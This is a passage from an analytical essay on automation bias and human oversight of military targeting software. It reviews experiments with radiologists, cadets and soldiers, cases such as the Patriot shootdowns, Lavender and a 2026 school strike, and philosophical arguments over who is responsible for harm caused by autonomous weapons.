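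Wrong advice from a machine can mislead even experts who have the evidence in front of them. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists. It fell less among very experienced ones, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

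Warning people about AI errors may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants did an easy task, sorting patterns of dark and light cells, with or without advice from a simulated AI system. On the patterns where the advice was wrong, people who had it made errors 32 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for people without it. In a later phase, the error rate was 24 per cent among people who had received the advice but no information about AI errors, 15 per cent among those who had received both, and 6 per cent among those who had worked without AI.

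### People with military training

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024), the largest study of advice in a military task, surveyed 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

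How often people changed their answer after AI advice varied with their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the least of this background changed their answer an estimated 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for those with a little more and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

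Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The respondents also had little reason to trust their own judgment. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they got an average of 2.65 aircraft right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. The survey dates from 2022, when most people had much less experience of AI than they have now.

In 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough to check the advice, the cadets changed to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after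 adjusting for differences between the groups.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference. The young civilians responded about equally to tested advisers and those still in testing.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the difference, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent, and people who can do a task need less advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the three years between the surveys are harder to adjust for.

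They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than bias. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include cases where the cadets already agreed with the advice. The cadets had 516 trials, and if the advice was correct in about half of them, the 229 reported rejections would be nearly nine-tenths of all the correct advice. But cadets who recognise most aircraft would usually have answered correctly before seeing the advice, and so had nothing to change.

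Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias.

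This finding seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. The participants had military experience, and the system resembled one an army uses. But the experiment compared two sources of advice, so it does not show how many wrong recommendations the participants would have caught. A person who trusts software less than an intelligence officer may still trust both too much. A reader commenting on Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) also questions whether people behave differently when they know researchers are studying them. Shereshevsky himself calls it a single study with clear limitations.

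Advice can also change soldiers' moral judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot assistant or a human one. They then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of these 30 changed again. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway, but the proportion who changed after the first advice was almost the same with a robot as with a human.

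### A thousand recommendations

None of these experiments measured how many errors a reviewer catches in a real headquarters. A hypothetical example shows why that rate matters. Suppose targeting software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. An officer reviews each one, rejects 20 of the wrong ones and approves everything else. He has then approved 980 strikes, 80 of them wrong. The log would show that a person approved all 80, but not how carefully he examined them.

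The review reduced the proportion of strikes that were wrong from 10 per cent to 8.2 per cent (80 out of 980). A slower review would presumably reduce it further. The next table is based on guessed catch rates and the assumption that the officer never rejects a correct recommendation.

| Time per case | Wrong ones caught | Wrong ones approved | Wrong share of approved strikes | Hours for 1,000 cases |
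|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5 | 95 | 9.5% | 5.6 |
| 1 minute | 20 | 80 | 8.2% | 16.7 |
| 5 minutes | 50 | 50 | 5.3% | 83.3 |
| 10 minutes | 70 | 30 | 3.2% | 166.7 |

If the headquarters has only 16.7 hours of an officer's time, it can review 1,000 cases at a minute each or 100 cases at ten minutes each. With 100 cases, about 10 recommendations are wrong and the officer catches 7, so 3 wrong strikes go ahead, compared with 80 when he reviews 1,000 cases. Most of that improvement comes from reviewing fewer cases, because he would approve only 8 wrong strikes even if he still caught just a fifth of the errors. However, he also approves only 90 correct strikes instead of 900, which a commander at war may not accept.

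Shereshevsky thinks the number of targets AI can find is a greater danger than automation bias. He imagines a traditional process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty in a day. The law permits but does not require armies to attack lawful targets, and they used to leave many alone because they could not find or process them all, a limit that software removes. More people could then die even if every recommendation were correct and every officer were attentive. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether armies in a bitter war would cause much less destruction without the software.

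Distrusting the software does not necessarily make an officer a better reviewer. Suppose it recommends 1,000 strikes, 100 of them wrong, and he rejects 300 without being able to tell which are wrong. On average, he stops 30 wrong strikes and 270 correct ones. Of the 700 he approves, 70 are wrong, so the error rate is still 10 per cent. His distrust saves some lives by reducing the number of strikes, but it does not improve his ability to distinguish fighters from civilians.

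Improving the software may make reviewers worse at catching its errors while still reducing the number of wrong strikes. A research survey by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So an officer might catch only one error in ten if the software were right 99 per cent of the time. Only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations would then be wrong, and he would approve 9 wrong strikes, far fewer than 80. An instrumentalist can reasonably argue that the more accurate software is the better choice, even though the officer reviewing its output now contributes almost nothing.

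### The Patriot shootdowns

In spring 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado with a crew of two and a US Navy F/A-18. All three airmen died. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because crews habitually relied on the automatic settings.

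The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, reported that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of the way the aircraft was flying. The criteria for that classification were too broad, and the Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising standard threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

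In 2005 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot missile defense system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. Such reliance on automation might be necessary under a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, there were roughly four thousand friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a rare misclassification was likely to involve a friendly aircraft.

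People often cite these accidents as examples of automation bias. The crews did accept a wrong classification, but they were also doing what the army had taught them to do. Kahn and colleagues attribute the fault to a decision by senior officers, not to an individual's psychology, when an organisation's procedures direct operators to trust a system more than it deserves. An experiment on individual operators would not detect this kind of fault.

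Ignoring a machine can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected that identification. The navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship.

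### Lavender

In April 2024 two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an investigation of an Israeli army system called Lavender. The investigation relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that early in the war in Gaza the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the investigation, the army had checked a sample and knew that about one identification in ten was wrong. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man.

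The army denied this, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources. It called its information systems "merely tools for analysts" and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. This reply is plainly instrumentalist. It is a good reply if the analysts examined each target independently, but calling the system a tool does not show that they did.

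Researchers disagree about whether decisions made with Lavender took only 20 seconds. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted under Schneier's post, says that reports suggest they did. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They cite later Washington Post reporting and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. The approval records that could settle the question are not public.

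The number of targets makes the allegation easier to understand. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one person. At ten minutes each, it takes more than 6,000 hours, or about 770 shifts. A large army can staff 770 shifts, so a short review, if it happened, was a choice about staffing and speed.

The reports and the Israeli experiment are compatible. A soldier who is wary of software in a survey may approve its recommendations quickly during a war, when a superior is asking for more targets and there is a long list to review. If the reports are true, they would then be evidence about orders and workload as much as about trust in machines.

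### The war on Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. According to UN and Iranian officials, at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval compound and had once been inside its perimeter.

Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that American forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which reportedly ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the strikes. More than 120 Democratic members of the House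 of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had been used to identify the school in Iran as a target and whether a person had checked the target.

An early Semafor report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), cites former officials who think the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that analysts had failed to notice or record the school. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again a day or two before the strike, but they would have had little reason to doubt the entry unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the disaster, because even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

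In *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (September 2026), Chennamkulath described Bloomberg's account of a Pentagon inquiry that the department had not released. According to Bloomberg, the causes of the strike included an outdated intelligence record, the speed of the campaign and reliance on AI. Chennamkulath adds that the reporting does not establish that AI itself chose the target.

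| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| American forces used AI to speed up targeting | A public statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region |
| Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications | Press reports |
| The intelligence record on the school was out of date | Press accounts of official findings that the Pentagon has not released |
| Reliance on AI contributed to the strike | Bloomberg's account of the inquiry; Semafor's sources blamed people |
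| An AI system chose the school | No public finding |

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Cooper's statement that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI turns hours or days of work into seconds. Both parts may be true of the Minab strike. A person may well have approved it and may have had no practical way of learning about the school. People had written the outdated record, but it would have misled the reviewer much as wrong advice from software would.

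The public record does not show whether Claude's drafts influenced anyone's decision about a target. There is no good experimental evidence on the question either, because the studies of soldiers used short recommendations rather than written arguments. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but found no direct test of this among the studies it reviewed. A well-written legal justification could reassure an officer more than a score of 87 per cent, but it could also give him more statements to check.

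### Does approval amount to control?

The experiments are relevant to the claim that users keep control, and to the weaker claim that devices influence people's choices. They do not refute instrumentalism as a whole, because they do not test whether machines have values, and measurements of error rates cannot settle the moral claim that users are responsible.

Some of the evidence fits the instrumentalist view well. The cadets considered how thoroughly their adviser had been tested, as sensible users of a tool would. Warnings and better information also changed how people responded. The human assistant changed the minds of as large a proportion of cadets as the robot did. Commanders have long taken advice from staff officers without being thought to have lost control. Much of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary influence of advice on people who are unsure.

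Holbrook and colleagues came closest to isolating the influence of a device's design, because their robots gave equally worthless advice in different styles. People changed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1 per cent of those with a plain machine that displayed text. The design had a slight effect, far smaller than the effect of a machine disagreeing at all.

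The evidence counts heavily against the belief that requiring a person to approve each strike gives that person control over the strikes. Holbrook's participants and the radiologists had the final decision every time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, find a similar belief behind American policy. The Pentagon's directive does not cover software that only recommends targets, and they argue that such software has received little scrutiny because officials wrongly presume it leaves people in charge.

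An instrumentalist can give up this belief and keep the rest of the view. He would say that an officer controls the strikes to the extent that he can tell good recommendations from bad ones and stop the bad ones. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* even calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself. But this revised instrumentalism can no longer assume that the user is in control. Someone has to measure, for each system and each workload, how many of the hundred wrong recommendations the officer catches.

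## Who is responsible when the tool selects the target

Even if an armed force measured exactly how many wrong recommendations its officers catch, it would still have to decide who is responsible for the ones they miss. This is harder with an autonomous weapon, because nobody approves the individual target. Some philosophers think such weapons can create a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be blamed for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in a 2004 article about machines that learn.

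### Sparrow's argument by elimination

The best-known argument for a responsibility gap in war comes from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an uncrewed aircraft, directed by AI, bombing enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned: it understands the situation and acts deliberately, perhaps to avoid the burden of guarding prisoners or to avenge other robots. A pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom prosecutors should charge when an AI does it.

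He first considers the programmers. If they were negligent, they are to blame. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. And a machine that learns from experience may act in ways its programmers neither intended nor could predict, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

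The commander who sent the aircraft is the next candidate. An artillery officer is held responsible for shells that land off target, and armed forces want to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it, so it would be unfair to punish her for its choice.

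The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that a being can be responsible only if people can punish it, and that punishment must involve suffering. A machine whose suffering moved us as a person's does would itself be a moral person. Its death in battle would then matter as much as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever become moral persons. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls the resulting worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

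Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that somebody be answerable for the people it kills. Enemies are owed that much respect, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He allows for accidents in which nobody is to blame, but he rules out a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers helps explain how a weapon could choose without being responsible. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes decisions that his commander does not control, but he doesn't fully understand what he is doing. People still blame commanders who send children into battle. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. Sparrow could answer that the conviction was for using the children, not for the killings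 they committed. An officer who released an uncontrollable weapon might likewise be guilty only of releasing it. Sparrow thinks the dead are owed more than that, but the officer would still bear some responsibility.

Sparrow's argument is also narrower than its reputation suggests. It concerns machines that have something like beliefs and desires of their own, and he said that the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He did see a version of the problem in decision support, where a pilot attacks an aircraft because the computer has labelled it hostile. If the label is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame, and the same is true of an officer who approves a strike on a wrongly labelled van.

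### Three ways to respond

David Gunkel sorts responses to responsibility gaps into three kinds and sees drawbacks in each. People can keep treating machines as tools, however capable they become, and look for the responsible person. They can treat machines as moral agents. Or they can treat responsibility as shared between people and machines.

Treating machines as agents is of little help after a wrongful strike. An army could dismantle the drone, but that would do nothing for the victim's relatives and might let the contractor escape blame. Engineers can still build moral limits into a weapon, as long as nobody concludes that the weapon can then be blamed for what it does.

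Sharing responsibility makes sense among people. When several factories poison a river, a court may hold each one liable for the whole damage, so that the victims are paid even if one factory has closed. Holding the machine liable as well achieves nothing, since it cannot pay, explain itself or regret anything. Once the machine is excluded, this response comes close to a tool view in which the "user" is everyone who built, bought, tested and launched the weapon.

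### The tool view at full strength

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, the philosopher Michael Robillard rejects Sparrow's account of autonomous weapons. Sparrow's argument works only if the weapon makes genuine decisions (otherwise they would be the commander's) but is not responsible for them. Robillard thinks this combination is incoherent, and that an autonomous weapon only carries out decisions people made earlier. "Incoherent" is too strong, because children make decisions for which they are not fully responsible. But children have wants and fears of their own, and Robillard can fairly ask what in a target-recognition program corresponds to these.

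A defender of the instrumentalist view can argue that if a weapon behaves predictably within known limits, the officer who launches it knows roughly what she is risking, as a gunner does. If nobody can predict what it will do, launching it is reckless, and she is to blame for that. The only other cases are rare errors by a well-tested weapon in careful hands, which are the accidents that Sparrow accepts. The argument is a good one, but it overlooks the officer who is neither reckless nor properly informed, because her superiors have wrongly told her that the weapon is well tested.

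In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Heller (2023) defends the tool view by examining the human alternative to these weapons. He argues that critics compare the machine with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and does what he intends to do. Decades of psychological research suggest that frightened, exhausted people in combat are seldom like this. For Heller, the weapon remains "a mechanism for giving effect to its operator's intentions", even when the operator has chosen only a class of targets. He finds the same arrangement in much older weapons. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can attack any submarine within range. The Cold War CAPTOR mine listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at whichever one came near.

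Heller does not deny that autonomous weapons will cause some harms for which no court can convict anyone, but he argues that human soldiers do too. A war crime generally requires intent, knowledge or, under some rules, recklessness. A soldier who destroys an ambulance because he honestly takes it for a tank has committed no war crime, even if he was grossly careless. His commander can't be guilty of failing to prevent a crime either, because there was none. The lack of accountability is therefore an objection to autonomous weapons only if they make such unpunishable errors more often than soldiers do.

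He adds that the large number of people behind an autonomous weapon can make a conviction easier. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several policemen. The officer who launched it did not know that it could not tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested it did. A court could convict the programmer of aiding a war crime.

Recent history supports Heller on criminal law. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, describes an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and another American strike in 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Officials called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". The Pentagon disciplined 16 people over the first strike but brought no criminal charges, and it disciplined nobody over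 the second. But the first case shows that armed forces can hold people to account for carelessness that is not a crime. Heller's comparison leaves out much of the accountability that soldiers face because it counts only crimes.

Heller's standard can also favour weapons that leave a larger share of wrong strikes unpunished. Suppose that soldiers in a campaign would make 50 wrong strikes, 40 of them honest mistakes for which no court could convict anybody. Autonomous weapons would make 30, of which 29 would go unpunished. Heller should prefer the weapons, because fewer wrong strikes would go unpunished. But the unpunished share would rise from 80 to 97 per cent, so Sparrow, who objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, should prefer the soldiers. Anyone who might be hit has good reason to side with Heller, but a force in which almost nobody answers for a wrong strike also has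 less reason to reduce such strikes.

### Schwarz and Renic's reply

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) deny that the critics' case depends on an idealised soldier. They argue that the laws of war were written for flawed people and rest on the assumption that someone who understands what killing means will apply them. They object to a machine taking over a role that used to require human judgement, but do not claim that it decides as a person does. They consider the torpedo and the mine poor precedents because the weapons that worry critics will use AI to look for a much broader range of targets with much more independence.

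Heller also mentioned the old infantry practice of firing at a suspected position to make the enemy move or shoot back. Soldiers who do this don't know whom they may hit. Schwarz and Renic answer that the soldier, unlike a machine, still understands the act as a decision to kill. This is true, but the officer who launches an autonomous weapon understands that too, and the soldier should be compared with her when the question is who is responsible. Their stronger point is that the officer decides earlier than the soldier does, and about a wider class of targets.

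Schwarz and Renic's strongest criticism is of Heller's evidence. He relied partly on a company's own figure of 94.78 per cent for the accuracy of object recognition. He cited a promotional video on telling real guns from fake ones, about a product that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Neither source is much evidence of performance on a battlefield, and both are now too old to be much evidence about current software. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that autonomous weapons will one day behave better than people "an article of faith".

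In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) agrees that corporate claims need scepticism but insists that he has made a prediction that could turn out false. He would allow an autonomous weapon only where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. Autonomous weapons might meet that standard fairly soon at sea and in the air, but perhaps never in a crowded city. The state that wants to use the weapon would have to prove that it meets the standard. If the weapons never do, he says, he will happily join the campaign against them. He complains that his critics do not say what would change their minds.

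That is a fair complaint, and his standard is stricter than many governments would like. But the state that has to prove its case would usually be judging its own secret tests, and a lower error rate does not identify who should answer for the remaining errors. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects the framing of people versus weapons. In a passage that Heller quotes, she argues that armed forces mostly combine the two, so how they combine them matters more. Heller replies that people should be in the loop when the weapon is untrustworthy and out of it otherwise. This may be right about preventing errors, but a person outside the loop can still bear considerable responsibility.

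### Extending the will or handing it over

Wood (2026) gives a more precise version of the tool view. He calls a system "will-extending" if a competent person has decided what she wants to happen and the system brings it about, and "will-offloading" if a person lets the system's output replace her own judgement. He holds that people can meaningfully control a will-extending system without watching it while it runs.

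Wood's main example is a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and vibration but cannot tell them from bulldozers. A responsible officer keeps it away from building sites, or launches it at night when the drivers are at home. She may also limit the area and time in which it operates, and require several sensors to agree. If it still destroys a bulldozer, she is like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing, knowing that there may be civilians inside. Both are responsible for the risk they took. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks that control requires a human only in the policy loop.

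On this view, the officer who set up the air-defence battery had more control than the officer at the screen, which reverses the usual ranking. She chose the battery's sector and minimum speed, and although she took no part in the launch, the battery did what she had decided it should do. The officer at the screen approves every strike in person, but by the fortieth van he is accepting the software's recommendations without judging them himself. Wood treats decision-support software as the typical case of such offloading, though he grants that good design and training can prevent it.

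Wood makes the argument easier by assuming that armed forces act in good faith and by excluding weapons that keep learning in the field. His comparison with grenades is also less reassuring than he suggests. Grenade fragments scatter more or less at random, and soldiers know roughly how far they fly, whereas a learned classifier's errors come in clusters. If it confuses bulldozers with tanks, it may attack every bulldozer it meets. Wood says an officer who knows of the fault can plan around it, but that depends on somebody having found the fault and told her.

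### Tracking, tracing and a strike on a farm truck

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven take a middle position. They agree with the tool view that people must answer for what machines do, and with its critics that having a user is no guarantee of this. In 2018, building on the idea of guidance control, they proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Under the tracing condition, its conduct must lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and that others may rightly blame her for it. (It is enough if she is in a position to understand these things.)

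A hypothetical strike shows how the conditions work. A brigade has loitering munitions that search for truck-mounted rocket launchers. To stop rocket fire from a valley, a captain marks out a search area of four kilometres by three, sets a two-hour limit, and launches at two in the morning because she expects the farmers to be asleep. One munition hits a flatbed truck carrying irrigation pipes and kills a farmer and his son. The farmers have been irrigating at night for the past week because the district is rationing water during a drought.

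Months earlier, an engineer testing the weapon had reported that it often mistook pipes for launch tubes. A staff officer at the ministry then condensed her report into a one-page guide for the units and left out the warning to save space.

| Person | Knew about the pipes? | Knew where units would use the weapon? | What he or she could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test engineer | Yes | No | Report the fault, which she did |
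| Staff officer | Yes | In general: farming country | Keep the warning in the guide |
| Captain | No | Yes | Ask about night work in the valley |

One tests the tracking condition by changing the reasons and seeing whether the conduct changes. The munition attacked a truck carrying pipes, and it would have done the same if the cargo had been rockets. So the munition by itself does not track the difference between a rocket crew and a farmer. But the system can include the people around the machine. The captain chose the hour to spare farmers, and her choice would have worked two weeks earlier. It failed because nobody was responsible for telling her about the rationing and nobody could recall the munition after launch. The whole system therefore also fails the condition, but an army could repair these failures.

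The conduct does trace back to the staff officer. He had read about the pipes, knew that units would fight among farms, and could see that people would blame him if the omission killed someone. The engineer did her job. The captain accepted responsibility for the launch but did not know the one fact that would have changed her mind. A court might well convict none of them, since even the staff officer may not have realised what he was risking.

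Suppose instead that nobody had tested the weapon on farm vehicles. Responsibility for the strike would lie with whoever approved the weapon for use in farming country without that test. If the tests had been thorough and the confusion with pipes had still surprised every expert, nobody would be responsible. That would be either a genuine responsibility gap or the kind of accident that wars have always included. Such gaps become rarer as testing improves.

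Wood objects that the tracking condition is too demanding for machines. He argues that his office thermostat is under his control even if it lets the room get too cold for a visitor with a medical condition. The thermostat cannot take the visitor into account, and the fault lies with the host who forgot him. Wood adds that no law requires a weapon to follow moral reasons. According to him, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adapt to their surroundings. He is right that this conclusion is hasty, since the air-defence battery could meet the condition if somebody monitors friendly flights and switches it off in time. But his thermostat example is not an objection if the system includes the host, because the host is then the part that failed to respond to the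 visitor's needs.

### The moral crumple zone

After the strike on the farm truck, investigators will probably start with the captain, because her name is in the launch record. She could then become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator, who takes the blame for a system she could hardly control. Elish adds that a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation, unlike a car's, which protects the people inside.

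One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light went out when the controls signalled a valve to close, whether or not it had closed. The valve was stuck open, and early accounts blamed the operators for not realising it. Another case is the loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic in 2009, with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft.

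A later case shows that the nearest operator is not always innocent. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the software had not correctly identified her as a pedestrian and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for when the computer was driving. The safety driver had also been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver deserved some of the blame, but it is hard to believe that she deserved all of it.

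Elish warns about where blame tends to fall, but her idea cannot settle who deserves it, and an officer could misuse it to excuse inattention. The captain should be judged by what she could have found out. If the guide didn't mention pipes and she had no access to the test report, the launch record proves very little about whether she was at fault.

### Protecting accountability or misplacing it

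The tool view protects accountability against one excuse. In 2019, states accepted the rule that accountability cannot pass to machines. Under that rule, a defence ministry cannot close the matter by announcing that the munition made a mistake, because someone must still look for the person responsible.

The tool view does not specify which person is responsible, and "user" most naturally means the captain. This is harmless with a hammer, because the carpenter who swings it usually knows all he needs to. With the munition, the captain knew the valley, the engineer knew the fault, and only the staff officer was in a position to connect the two. This is compatible with the tool view, which already excuses the user of a badly made tool. An instrumentalist who takes that excuse seriously has to trace responsibility for the strike back to the staff officer. But the tool view makes it feel natural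 to stop at the launch record, which misplaces the blame.

The policy brief *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) uses "accountability surface" for the degree to which the people involved in using force can be held to account for undue harm. It treats each person, decision and technology in the process as a place where accountability may succeed or fail. An inquiry that examined only the captain would have missed most of these places.

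Armed forces can also assign responsibility in advance. A navy may relieve a captain of command after her ship runs aground, even if she was asleep at the time, and officers accept the post on those terms. An officer could accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon in the same way, which would weaken Sparrow's objection that it is unfair to punish her for what she could not control. But the navy's rule is tolerable because the captain can inspect her ship and refuse to sail, and because she loses her command rather than her liberty. If an officer is not allowed to read the weapon's test report and would ruin her career by refusing the weapon, her agreement does little to make punishing her fair.

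Under international law, a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even when no individual deserves punishment and no court convicts anybody. It can also compensate a family without admitting a violation. For the farmer's widow, compensation may matter more than a trial. But compensation would not meet Sparrow's demand that she learn who was responsible and what their reasons were. To meet that demand, the ministry would have to show her the test report with the warning about pipes.

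## What policy would change if tools shape their users

If the ministry had given the captain its test report before the launch, the farmer and his son might still be alive. Rules on what a force must test, who must read the results and what an operator must see on the screen apply long before anyone launches a weapon. Instrumentalists and their critics can both support such rules, but critics think they matter far more.

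### Rules for users and rules for tools

An instrumentalist policy mainly regulates how people use software. Armed forces give clear orders about what their software is for, train its operators and hold them liable for misuse. Engineers test the software to make sure it works. Critics of instrumentalism would keep these rules and add others about how the software presents its results and how fast people have to work with it. They would also cover decision-support software, which rules for autonomous weapons usually leave out.

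| Problem | Rule about use | Additional rule about design or pace |
|---|---|---|
| The officer approves vans by habit | Order him to examine each one | Limit the number of vans per hour |
| One phone accounts for most of the score | Train him to ask about sources | Make the panel show the sources |
| The software mistakes pipes for launch tubes | Tell units to keep it away from farms | Refuse to buy it until the maker fixes the fault |
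| Nobody finds out which strikes were wrong | Discipline officers whose errors come to light | Record what the officer saw and check a sample of strikes |

An officer who has to assess sixty vans an hour cannot obey an order to study each one for ten minutes. The order makes him easier to blame without improving his judgment. An instrumentalist can reply that the order is a bad one and that a competent commander would reduce the number of vans. But that reduction is a limit on pace, and someone still has to decide whether the commander may lift it when the war goes badly.

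### Human agency from design to use

The most detailed proposals come from the AutoPractices Project, which Bode led. Its toolkit, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), contains 54 practices for governments, developers and armed forces. It covers autonomous weapons and decision support, and divides a system's life into nine stages, from the decision to develop it to its retirement. Twenty-nine practices belong to the first four stages, which end with testing, and only six concern command and use in operations. One collaborator explained that if people do not exercise agency early, "at the use stage, it might be too late".

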